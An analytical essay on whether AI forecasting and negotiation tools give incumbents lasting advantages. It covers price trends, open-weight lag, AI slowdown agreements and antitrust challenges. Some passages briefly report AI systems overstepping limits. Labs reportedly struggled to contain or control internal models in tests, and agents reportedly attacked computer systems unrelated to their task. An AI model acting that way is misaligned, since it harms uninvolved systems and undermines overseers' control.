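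A bigger concern is that laboratories may stop releasing their best models at all. According to the Axios report, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely, and both companies have had trouble containing or controlling some of them in tests. Some employees think the problems are fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

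A laboratory might be right to keep a model internal for safety reasons, but it would then be the model's only user. That would be the clearest case yet of an incumbent getting the best tool first, even if no one intended to win better terms. It would also be awkward for agreements over AI, because the laboratory would be using advice from a system that the other parties had never seen.

There are two reasons to be less alarmed. First, employees who doubt they can control a model should hesitate to let it negotiate for the company, because a model that ignores its instructions endangers its own side before anyone else. Second, the reports on internal models, which concern safety, describe no case of a laboratory using one to bargain with a government, a customer or a rival. The lack of reported cases is only weak reassurance, because a company that had used a private model to prepare for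 talks would have no reason to announce it, and the other side could not tell from the terms alone.

### What states have that others cannot buy

Intelligence agencies were interested in this kind of forecasting before AI was good at it. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, funded the tournaments between 2011 and 2015 in which Tetlock's team identified its first superforecasters. If Cassi wins military customers, they would be continuing that interest with AI. How much agencies already rely on AI for strategic forecasts is mostly secret, and the public scores are for systems that use published information.

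Governments' private information may well matter more than their choice of model. A government can give a rented model its embassies' reports, intercepted messages and records of past talks, none of which a start-up or a small country could buy. Forethought's proposed tool for analysing public sources would help others catch up on that information, but it would not reveal what a minister told colleagues last week. A state that knows what the minister said can give its delegate the other side's actual limit. In the experiments, knowing that limit helped the strongest models far more than having accurate probabilities.

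Even a great power may have trouble with its AI suppliers. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* recounts how the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given to an American company. Many people saw this as an attempt to punish the company. Traders' estimate of what Anthropic would be worth when it went public fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within days. The episode suggests that a state and its leading laboratories are better treated as separate incumbents, since each can withhold something the other wants.

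A country with no leading AI laboratory has less to bargain with. It can rent a foreign model, but the supplier, and perhaps the supplier's government, could then cut off its access or see what it asks. A ministry that enters its fallback position and asks how the other side will respond is putting its most valuable secret on a computer it doesn't control. A careful government may therefore not use such a tool for sensitive talks, even if it is cheap and widely available.

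Export controls limit access more directly. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. A government short of chips could still make a few forecasts, since FutureSearch's took five minutes. But the shortage would make it harder to run an analysis that needs a hundred thousand forecasts, or to train a rival model. Most countries are not targets of these rules and are likely to be limited more by their computing budgets than by the law.

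### What everyone else can get

Strong general models are the main evidence against the claim that incumbents get the best tools first. In July, Alexander estimated that ordinary chatbots were 9 to 12 months behind the specialised forecasters, and by November he had reduced his estimate to about six months. He expected the general models to match top human forecasters by the end of the year. Many people already use these products. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% daily. Few of these employees use it to make forecasts, but they could.

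Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he changed his mind a year later. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he reports that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. A delegation of three people has no time for that sort of drudgery. De Neufville thinks AI could make this kind of forecasting "a tool everyone can use".

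Forethought nonetheless expects organisations to be the main users, because of time and computing cost. Those reasons no longer apply to a single forecast, but they still apply to an analysis that covers every likely proposal, reads a ministry's private files and is repeated whenever the news changes. On present evidence, the first of the five claims is wrong about access to good forecasts but probably right about their most demanding uses. Sharp and colleagues predicted much the same split.

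Organisations also have people whose job is to use the answer, an advantage that Forethought's two reasons leave out. A forecasting system needs a precise question, and someone has to decide which question is worth asking. De Neufville notes that decision-makers can do little with a probability alone, because they also need to know why an event is likely and what would change its chances. Harford thinks the process is often as useful as the number, since a good scenario exercise makes experts and officials think through possibilities together. A ministry with a single overworked official can afford the $8 forecast but may have nobody free to work out what to ask, whereas one with a planning staff can buy the forecast and hold the exercise as well.

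## How long does a head start last?

An analysis that needs a hundred thousand forecasts is too expensive for most small ministries today, but in two years it may cost no more than a consultant's report. By then, a great power may be running ten million forecasts. How long its lead lasts depends on whether good tools get cheaper faster than their richest users can turn extra money into better results.

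### How fast prices fall

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

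If a tool now costs k times what a user can pay, and its price falls 13-fold a year, the wait until the user can afford it is:

years = ln(k) / ln(13)

A tool that costs 10 times a buyer's budget becomes affordable in about 0.9 years, and one that costs 100 times the budget becomes affordable in about 1.8 years. If forecasts follow the same trend, the price of the hundred thousand forecasts would fall from $800,000 today to $8,000 in 1.8 years.

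How fast costs fall depends on the task and on how new the ability is. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold for games. The cost of a given level of performance was falling 75-fold a year when a model first reached it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. The newest tools might therefore spread sooner than they would at the average pace. If the pace slowed steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over the two years, a tool that was initially 10 times too expensive would be affordable in about 7 months, and one 100 times too expensive in about 16 months.

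*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices are falling more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a tool 100 times too expensive would take between 2 and 2.9 years to become affordable. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies are selling at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the fall. Another pointed out that finished work also needs retries, checks and a person's approval, and the cost of these probably falls much more slowly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, seems to be growing much faster than supply, which could cause shortages and keep prices up for a while.

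### How far behind the alternatives are

A user who can't afford the best model can download an open-weight one. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January 2026. On its index of general ability, the gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's estimate in October 2025 was three months, so the lag has grown slightly.

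The lag is longer on some tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, analyzed 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. Developers can train a model for a public test, so the secret tests are probably a better guide to unfamiliar work such as a treaty negotiation.

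Open-weight models may also be weak at forecasting. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time while AI agents forecast 330 events. An agent scored 1 for full confidence in the right answer, 0 for making no forecast and −1 for full confidence in a wrong answer. GPT 5.5 did best by a wide margin. The open-weight models, running in the software their developers recommend, averaged below zero, which is worse than making no forecast. Their scores rose above zero with software that gave them a better memory and a procedure for forecasting. Models that are a few months behind in general ability can therefore be much further behind in forecasting, though better software can close part of the gap.

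Alexander estimated in November that general models also trail the specialist forecasters, by about six months. The best open-weight models are about four months behind the closed general ones, so someone who asks an open-weight model for a forecast without any special software may be roughly ten months behind the best available system. They are even further behind a laboratory's unreleased models.

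### What more computing power buys

Forethought's warning that "the rich get richer" applies only if forecasts keep improving as a user spends more on inference compute. If they stop improving at some level of spending, anyone who can afford that level gets forecasts as good as the richest user's.

One is reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model works before it answers. Goel and colleagues ran GPT 5.5 at all five of its settings. Accuracy improved up to the second-highest setting, but the highest brought no further gain.

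A party can also gain accuracy by averaging more forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one forecasting system, found that averaging even a few forecasts was more accurate than using a single one, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. This gain should soon level off. If the random errors are independent, averaging n forecasts divides their contribution to the Brier score, a measure of forecast error, by n. Averaging five forecasts removes 80% of that contribution and averaging fifteen removes 93%, so running a million instead of fifteen could remove only the last 7%. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the forecasts share, such as one caused by a misleading article that every copy has read.

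The money is better spent on settling disagreements between forecasts. In the *AIA Forecaster* tests, a single forecast had an average Brier score of 0.1199, where lower is better. An AI supervisor that read ten forecasts and picked the one it judged best scored 0.1191, barely an improvement. A supervisor that ran new searches to resolve the disagreements among the ten scored 0.1125. But in a separate comparison, a simple formula that moves probabilities away from 50%, turning 70% into 81% for example, brought almost as large a gain, and it costs practically nothing.

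A good procedure can also replace expensive reasoning. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) had AI agents start with a mathematical model where one was suitable, such as a standard formula for the chance that a share price crosses a threshold. The agents then looked for relevant facts that the model left out and multiplied the odds by a factor for each one. For example, a starting probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. News that doubles the odds makes them 2 to 4, which raises the forecast to 33%.

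Cao and colleagues tested this on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. At low reasoning effort, agents that searched and reasoned freely got much worse, while agents following the procedure got only somewhat worse. The procedure also beat three "deep research" agents, which browse dozens of pages and write long reports, and it cost less per question than any of them. But many of the questions were about share and cryptocurrency prices, which suit this approach. The procedure helped much less on Polymarket's sports questions. There is also no standard formula for the chance that a government will accept an inspection clause.

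The evidence on negotiation is thinner. When Liang and Xu raised GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from low to medium, the value of its deals, after allowing for delay, rose from 70.7% to 76.9% of the maximum. High effort raised it to 78.5%, a further gain small enough to be due to chance. But both sides were copies of GPT-5.2, apparently with the same setting each time, so the experiment could not show how the two sides divide the value when one uses more reasoning effort than the other.

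Some spending may give users an advantage that lasts much longer. In Goel and colleagues' replay, GPT 5.5's top answer was right 24.8% of the time when it received each day's news, but 17.9% when it had only the news from before the replay began. In another test, it forecast each event one day ahead. Its accuracy was 31.2% when it could search repeatedly, about twice its accuracy with the results of a single search. A user who can pay for constant searching on many topics therefore has an advantage over one who asks only once.

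A negotiator who wants to know what a concession would *cause* could use an almost unlimited amount of computing. A rival that slows down after receiving a concession might have slowed down anyway. Alexander describes a way to isolate the concession's effect by forecasting the outcome under every combination of the other factors that might matter. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, and each extra factor doubles the number. At $8 a forecast, ten factors would cost about $8,000, and twenty would cost more than $8 million.

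At least one company tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI systems' causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed. If the method proves accurate, it would be the best example so far of a tool whose benefits keep growing with spending, which favours the richest user. For a single ordinary question, the evidence so far suggests that the gains level off at a price many organisations can pay.

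### How an early lead could sustain itself

Better tools might also help their owner find the next good tool. In an essay on how AI could change people's ability to work out what is true, Forethought argues that better reasoning tools make it easier to recognise what would improve your reasoning further. A ministry with a reliable forecaster could use it to assess competing products, while a ministry with a poor one might trust its bad advice about what to buy.

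In the past, such cycles faded because people had to keep making an effort and because others had time to adapt. Forethought thinks AI could weaken both constraints by reducing the effort people need to make and by changing things faster than institutions can respond. It also expects a limit to how good reasoning can get, since some events are too complex or random to predict, but thinks that limit is still far off.

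Goel and colleagues have some evidence that a bad start is hard to overcome. They gave five models the initial forecasts of the weakest one and let them revise these over the three months. The models learned the outcomes as events occurred and knew that their scores were below zero. None got back to zero, the score for making no forecasts, although the stronger models had done much better when they started from their own forecasts. The experiment tested how models revise forecasts, so it only loosely supports Forethought's argument about choosing tools.

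An actor could also spend the profits from good forecasts on making better ones. That cycle keeps growing only if each round of spending earns more than it cost. Later rounds become less profitable if returns level off or competitors have similar tools. The cycle is more plausible for an actor with few competitors, such as a great power, than for a trader in a crowded market.

Private information is a more durable advantage because cheaper computing doesn't make it cheaper to obtain. Forethought notes that analysis is often most valuable where people hide the most, and that automated analysis of public sources would give them another reason to be careful about what they reveal. Public information could therefore become less useful just as everyone gets the tools to analyse it, which would favour states with intelligence services. But private information helps only if a party's delegate can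 exploit it. The car sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment gained nothing from knowing the buyer's priorities. Some private information, such as a fund's 20 years of trading records, stays useful, but some goes out of date quickly. A minister's instructions, for example, may be worthless after an election.

### Why cheaper tools may leave the gap as it was

A party that can spend 100 times as much as another can still buy 100 times as much computing after prices fall. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the poorer party stays about 1.8 years behind the richer one in how much computing it can buy.

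If the richer party also quadruples its spending every year while the poorer one's budget stays the same, the delay grows by about half a year annually. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about that fast and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Most of that money presumably pays for training models and serving customers, but the total gives an idea of what a laboratory could spend on an important negotiation.

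Better methods spread to both sides as well. Cao and colleagues tested their procedure with a large and a small OpenAI model, and on Polymarket the Brier scores were:

| Model | Searching and reasoning freely | Following the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1342 | 0.1225 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.1387 | 0.1270 |

A user with the small model and the procedure beats a user with only the large model. Once both users have the procedure, the one with the large model leads by 0.0045, the same margin as before. On Kalshi, another prediction market, the procedure narrowed the gap between the two models by about a fifth.

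Whether an unchanged gap matters depends on what the parties are using the tools for. If two firms are bidding for the same company, only the relative lead matters, and a forecasting tool that would have helped a firm win last year's auction is no help against a rival with a better one this year. When parties are looking for a deal that benefits both, the absolute quality of their tools matters. Suppose two states' tools find a deal worth 80 and the better-equipped state takes 60% of it, leaving the other with 32. If both sides' tools improve and find a deal worth 100, the same split gives the weaker state 40. Even if its share fell to a third, it would get slightly more than before, although the difference between the two states' gains would have roughly doubled.

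Falling prices are a good reason to expect weaker parties to get more from AI-assisted deals over time, but not to expect them to get equal terms. The gap can close where extra spending stops improving results, because a rich party's larger budget no longer helps it. This seems likely for single forecasts. It is less likely for analyses that cover every possible proposal, and the parties would still have unequal private information.

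### When six months could decide something permanent

Major treaties usually take years to negotiate, so a delegation that starts with poor tools may well have good ones before the talks end. But the early months could matter most. In Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations, the final price depended heavily on the first price proposed, and the first draft of a treaty might have a similar influence on the final text.

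A six-month lead is most dangerous when the parties sign an agreement during those months and cannot easily reopen its terms. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, made a temporary lead permanent. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. An AI treaty that gave special rights to whoever had the most capable models on a particular date could also make a lead of a few months permanent. A merger can be just as final for sellers. If a buyer's forecasts reveal a start-up's value six months before its owners can see it, the owners may sell for too little and be unable to reverse the sale when they get better tools.

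The weaker party can sometimes wait for a better deal. Suppose it would get 40 from a deal today, or 50 in six months because its tools would have improved relative to the other side's. Waiting is worthwhile if it values a gain in six months at more than 80% of the same gain today. A small firm with other customers might be that patient, but a country that fears what a rival's AI will do in the meantime might not be. The stronger side also has good reason to hurry the weaker one. A right to renegotiate after six months would help more, since the unequal terms would last only until the review rather than, for example, the full 30 years of a treaty.

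## Do unequal tools make agreements over AI harder or less fair?

An agreement to slow, share or monitor AI development affects many people who take no part in the talks, whereas overpaying for a bicycle in Anthropic's test market hurt only the buyer. Such an agreement may also achieve little if one important developer stays out.

AI companies are already discussing such agreements. In September 2026, Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposed three steps:

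1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they improve their models, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that by late November, evaluators had started work at Anthropic and the White House had taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A shared limit on the speed of AI development will be much harder to negotiate than a hotline.

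Unequal tools could make an agreement over AI fail, or lead to terms that are unfair to a weaker party or to outsiders. In *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, Ammann traces both problems to a poor understanding of the world. Parties may sign deals that don't serve their interests, or sign nothing because they can't agree on what is true.

Distrust of a better-informed rival would mainly make agreements fail, while collusion among stronger parties would make unfair agreements succeed. There are also hopeful arguments that good judgement among a few decision-makers may be enough to prevent failure, and that outsiders can use the same tools to block unfair deals.

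Ammann is fairly relaxed about unequal gains, provided everyone's resources grow fast enough. If Alice starts with 2 and Bob with 1, and both double every year, Bob always has half as much as Alice, but he is also only one year behind her. The gap stays at one year only if they grow at the same rate. If Bob's resources grow by 80% a year instead, he is about three years behind after a decade. Some things that states bargain over, such as votes on an international body, don't grow at all, so a country that gets too few can't wait for more.

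### When a better-informed rival wants to slow down

A laboratory that knows its rival has better forecasts is like the company buyer who should treat the owner's willingness to sell as bad news. If the rival has worked out how a slowdown would affect each laboratory and still wants one, the slowdown probably favours the rival. But it may also protect both laboratories from the same danger, which can be a good enough reason to accept it.

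Suppose a leading laboratory and a smaller one are considering a slowdown on fixed terms. The extra safety is worth s to each. The slowdown also shifts competitive advantage worth v from the smaller laboratory to the leader, where v is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. When v is negative, the advantage shifts to the smaller laboratory instead. The leader therefore gains s + v and the smaller laboratory gains s − v. Together they always gain 2s, so the slowdown is always worthwhile for the pair.

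If only the leader can predict v, it will agree whenever v is above −s. The smaller laboratory can work this out, so it should expect any slowdown the leader wants to cost it an average of (10 − s)/2 in competitive advantage. Its expected gain from agreeing is:

s − (10 − s)/2 = (3s − 10)/2

This is positive only when s is greater than about 3.3, a third of the largest possible shift. The results for a small and a large safety gain are:

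| Safety gain for each | Who can predict the shift | Chance of agreement | Leader's average gain | Smaller laboratory's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Neither | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Only the leader | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Both | 20% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 6 | Neither | 100% | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | Only the leader | 80% | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 6 | Both | 60% | 3.6 | 3.6 |

When the safety gain is small, the leader's better forecast prevents an agreement, which leaves the leader worse off too. The smaller laboratory accepts despite its suspicions when the safety gain is large, but the leader gets twice as much. So the more both sides have to fear from AI itself, the more likely unequal foresight is to produce an unfair agreement rather than none.

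Giving both laboratories the same forecaster can lead to fewer agreements than when only the leader can predict the shift, because each laboratory then refuses whenever it can see that it would lose. This happens with the larger safety gain. With equal foresight, every slowdown could go ahead if the laboratory that benefits could compensate the other, for example with money or computing power. An equal split would then give each laboratory the full safety gain.

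The smaller laboratory also has to know that the leader has a better forecaster before it has this reason for distrust. If the safety gain is 2 and the smaller laboratory wrongly believes that neither side can predict the shift, it will sign whenever the leader wants to, which is 60% of the time, and lose an average of 2 each time it signs. This mistake is plausible, because the people with weaker delegates in Project Deal didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. A laboratory that discovered the leader's advantage later would have a good reason to withdraw, so keeping the advantage secret might only delay the agreement's failure.

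Some reactions to Amodei's proposal show a similar suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers more time without sacrificing "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That may reassure Anthropic's investors and the American government, but it gives China a reason to be wary, especially because Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks cooperation.

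Even so, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly welcomed the proposals on the day they appeared, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. This is only weak evidence against the distrust argument, because welcoming a proposal doesn't commit a company to particular terms, and these companies probably have forecasting tools of similar quality. Karpf's suspicion doesn't directly support the argument either, since it is based on Anthropic's commercial position and would make sense even if nobody had an AI forecaster.

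Outside evaluators could confirm that each company had slowed down as promised, which would address the fear of cheating. But a company could still worry that the terms favoured the leader even if everyone obeyed them. The hotline with China avoids most of this problem because reporting an accident makes both countries safer and probably gives neither much of an advantage. Similar agreements should be possible even when one side has much better forecasts.

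### Agreements at everyone else's expense

A tool that helps rivals agree doesn't necessarily help anyone else. Forethought notes that small groups with clear interests often find it easier to recognise and act on what they have in common, which in extreme cases produces cartels and oligarchies. Part of the reason is that fewer pairs of members have to get along. Four AI companies form 6 pairs, while 193 countries form 18,528.

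In principle, cheap negotiation tools should therefore help large groups most, since these have more obstacles to remove. Forethought hopes the tools will help the public organise against exploitation by a few. But it expects diplomats to adopt them more slowly than businesses do, and coordination across whole societies may also lag. AI companies could then agree on a common position before the governments and citizens it affects have begun to form one.

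A slowdown is an awkward case because it resembles an ordinary cartel, with rivals agreeing to improve their products more slowly than competition would force them to. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges an agreement that breaks section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion between competitors. The plaintiffs, who want to represent subscribers nationwide, argue that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money.

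Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the case relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief said that its work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's statement as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the companies' decision to proceed without a waiver as evidence of intent.

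The complaint doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption, but they object to rivals deciding together. Their lead lawyer also makes a safety argument, that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control the safety rules.

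A complaint gives only one side's case, and public support for a slowdown may not amount to an agreement. Still, the lawsuit shows how hard it can be to tell a safety agreement from a cartel, even when the companies discuss it in public. It doesn't show that negotiation tools cause collusion, because nothing in either report suggests that the companies used AI to negotiate.

Antitrust experts disagree about how the law should treat agreements to slow AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them whether such agreements need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many of those thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help, such as letters on whether they would challenge a particular plan. One expert warned of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business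 lobby and didn't report how many experts answered, so the responses are useful as a range of opinions but not as a survey of the profession.

Another expert doubted that agencies should weigh safety against competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. In that case, engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, and lost. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI companies, the companies might have to show that their agreement didn't reduce competition, no matter how much it improved safety.

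American politicians have been suspicious too. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt in Congress to create an exemption, but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support one for such powerful companies. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission questioned whether companies that want both stricter rules and an exemption are sincere (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In business, a moat is whatever protects a company from new competitors.

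An AI slowdown could unintentionally favor the leading companies. A limit on how fast models may improve would keep them ahead for longer if it also applied to the companies trying to catch up. Fixed safety costs also take up a larger share of small companies' budgets. If outside evaluators cost $5 million a year, for example, they would take 0.05% of a laboratory's $10 billion budget but a quarter of a start-up's $20 million budget.

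Companies can avoid some of these suspicions by asking legislators to set the limits. Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, and would restrict how much AI may speed up its own development. The public could read such a bill and object before it took effect, but established companies with better analysis might still shape the details in their favour.

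### Is good judgement among a few people enough?

Most people will never take part in negotiations between laboratories and governments over AI. If a few leaders decide the outcome, giving them tools that help them see the danger clearly might protect everyone, even if nobody else has those tools.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, makes a similar argument in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*. She argues that tools that help people understand what is going on could help stop a small group from seizing power. If everyone correctly understood their own interests, she argues, an aspiring autocrat would struggle to win votes or a legislative majority, and courts and legislators would have more reason to resist.

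Hadshar doesn't think everyone needs to be that well informed. Some tools depend on wide use. For example, much of the benefit of a system that tracks how reliable public figures are comes from most people trusting and consulting it. But automated analysis of public sources could help even if only journalists had it, because they would publish what they found. Lawyers, academics and economists could draw on better evidence in the advice they already give. She also thinks software that helps people reflect on their decisions could matter a great deal even if only a few key decision-makers used it.

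Hadshar lists forecasting and scenario planning among the tools that could help if only "influential elites" adopted them, but she warns that they are dual-use, meaning they can serve both good and harmful purposes. Her note is more a list of possibilities than a finished argument. She wrote it in half an hour and deliberately presented the optimistic case, expecting others to argue the opposite.

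A leader's better judgement can help everyone else. Suppose a laboratory would gain 10 by racing ahead, but racing could cause a disaster in which the laboratory would lose 200 and the rest of the world far more. If its managers think the chance of disaster is 1%, their expected loss is 2, which is less than the gain, so they race. If they learn from a better forecast that the chance is actually 10%, their expected loss is 20, so they slow down. This makes the public much safer, even though it never saw the forecast.

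But if the laboratory would lose only 50 in the disaster, the same forecast gives an expected loss of 5, and the managers still race. They understand the danger, but other people would bear most of the harm. Narrow access therefore helps correct mistakes about shared dangers but does not reduce conflicts of interest. Hadshar similarly notes that a government could still collude with powerful companies against the public even if everyone understood their own interests.

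Amodei's change of mind partly supports the hopeful case. In 2023 he thought a slowdown made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. He writes that he came to favour one after AI began to speed up its own development in the summer of 2026, and after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Anthropic then committed itself to outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. But this is his own account of his reasons, and much of the evidence was public. He still rejects a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so seeing the danger more clearly has not ended the rivalry.

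The number of people who need good judgement also depends on how many can spoil the agreement. Suppose a slowdown works only if every important developer recognises the danger, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all of them do is 73% with three developers and 35% with ten. If better tools raise a developer's chance to 99%, giving them to only three of the ten raises the chance that all ten recognise the danger to 46%, while giving them to all ten raises it to 90%.

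Narrow access may therefore be enough to start a slowdown among the few companies at the frontier, but not to sustain one for long. If the leaders slow down, the developers of open-weight models, who are only months behind, will soon have to make the same decision, so they need good judgement too. And even if a slowdown among the leaders succeeds, being well informed does not make them share its benefits fairly.

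### Can outsiders use the same tools to stop a bad deal?

One reader warned Forethought that an authoritarian-leaning government might get these tools first and use its superior strategic insight to make its hold on power permanent. The government could do this without misleading the public, who might never learn that the tools existed.

One of Forethought's researchers agreed that unequal access mattered and wanted to see more work on it. Another participant in the discussion suggested that the tools might help counter their own misuse, because checking a proposal is often easier than devising one. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack would have to compare 512 possible swaps to find the best one, but either could check a particular swap by adding up a few values. Similarly, a citizens' group with a modest AI system might be able to tell that a treaty concentrates power, even if the group could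 not have drafted it.

This works only if the group can see the proposal and knows what to look for, as the participant acknowledged. A skilled drafter might hide the harm in two clauses that are each harmless alone. A treaty with 200 clauses has 19,900 possible pairs, and the drafter knows which one matters. Checking a proposal then loses some of its advantage over devising one, and computing power matters again. Outsiders can't check a secret agreement at all, however good their tools are.

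Outsiders may be unable to stop a harmful deal even when they can see it. Suppose two firms would each gain 10 from a deal that costs outsiders 50. The firms would give up the deal for any payment above 20, and the outsiders would be better off paying anything below 50. The outsiders would therefore stop the deal if they could foresee it and bargain as one.

Now suppose the outsiders are 50 people who each lose 1 from the deal. If finding out about it costs each of them 2, none of them will bother. An AI system that checks the deal once for everyone, at a total cost of 2, would cost them only 0.04 each. But they would still have to raise more than 20 together, and each would prefer the others to pay. If only 15 people contributed, they couldn't raise enough even if each gave the full 1 they stood to lose.

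Better detection may therefore achieve little by itself. If outsiders notice 80% of harmful deals in time but can organise against only a quarter of those, they stop 20% of all such deals. A perfect detector would raise that to 25%, while doubling their ability to organise would raise it to 40%. Tools that help large groups agree may help outsiders more than better forecasts would, but Forethought expects those tools to reach whole societies slowly.

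Paying firms to abandon harmful deals would also encourage them to propose more. The law can avoid this by making the firms pay instead. In *Buist*, the plaintiffs are seeking treble damages, or three times the loss the court finds. In the two-firm example, treble damages would be 150, so the deal would stop being worthwhile once the firms thought their chance of losing in court was above about 13%. A class action also makes it easier for subscribers to organise, because four of them can sue on behalf of the rest.

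But the plaintiffs could bring their case only because the companies had talked in public. If rivals worked through a confidential AI mediator, there might be no such statements to find. As a countermeasure, Forethought suggests that an oversight body have AI systems compare an institution's internal records with its public claims and show people only the irregularities. Catching an institution that is falsifying its records would require much better technology, and making companies hand over their data might require new laws.

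Tools that analyse rules have a similar problem. Forethought describes software that would examine a constitution, company charter or treaty for weaknesses and suggest repairs. It could also show coup plotters which weaknesses to exploit. Forethought thinks the software could be very beneficial if widely available and transparent, but harmful if only a few people had it. A head start is especially dangerous here because a group that uses it to take control can then stop anyone else from using the tool against them.

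Outsiders could also use these tools to block a good agreement. Suppose an agreed slowdown harms AI subscribers by 5 units, through worse products, and benefits the wider public by 50 units, through lower risk. The subscribers have reason to sue, and a forecasting tool might help them prove their loss. A court that refused to weigh safety against competition would disregard the public's larger gain.

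## What happened when weaker negotiators were given shared analysis or expert help?

Governments and universities lent weaker negotiators models, data and lawyers decades before language models existed. These cases are the closest thing to a trial of public provision, because they involved states negotiating real treaties. They are hard to interpret because nobody could run the same talks both with and without the help.

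### A seabed mine inside a computer

At the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, more than 150 countries spent eight years negotiating a treaty on the use of the oceans. By 1977 they had settled many of the big issues in principle, but developing countries would not commit to the rest without a deal on mining the deep seabed. Parts of the Pacific floor hold lumps of ore, called nodules, that contain nickel, copper and cobalt. The UN had declared such resources the "common heritage of mankind", so mining companies would have to pay a new international authority. Nobody had ever built such a mine. Developing countries expected large profits and wanted high payments, while industrialised countries expected much smaller profits and wanted low payments.

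A computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) helped the negotiators compromise. Lance Antrim, one of its builders, describes this in a chapter of *Coastal Zone and Continental Shelf Conflict Resolution*, edited by Nyhart (1985). The model grew out of a course on law and engineering and a graduate thesis about how regulation affects mining companies' investments. At first, each calculation took more than a day by hand. The US government's ocean agency then paid MIT to put the model on a computer because it wanted help regulating American companies.

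A user entered assumptions about metal prices, equipment, taxes and payments to the authority. The model added up the costs of exploration, mining, shipping and processing, compared them with the income from selling the metals, and calculated the project's internal rate of return, which is the yearly rate of profit on the money invested. For example, a project that costs 100 today and brings in 110 a year later has a return of 10%.

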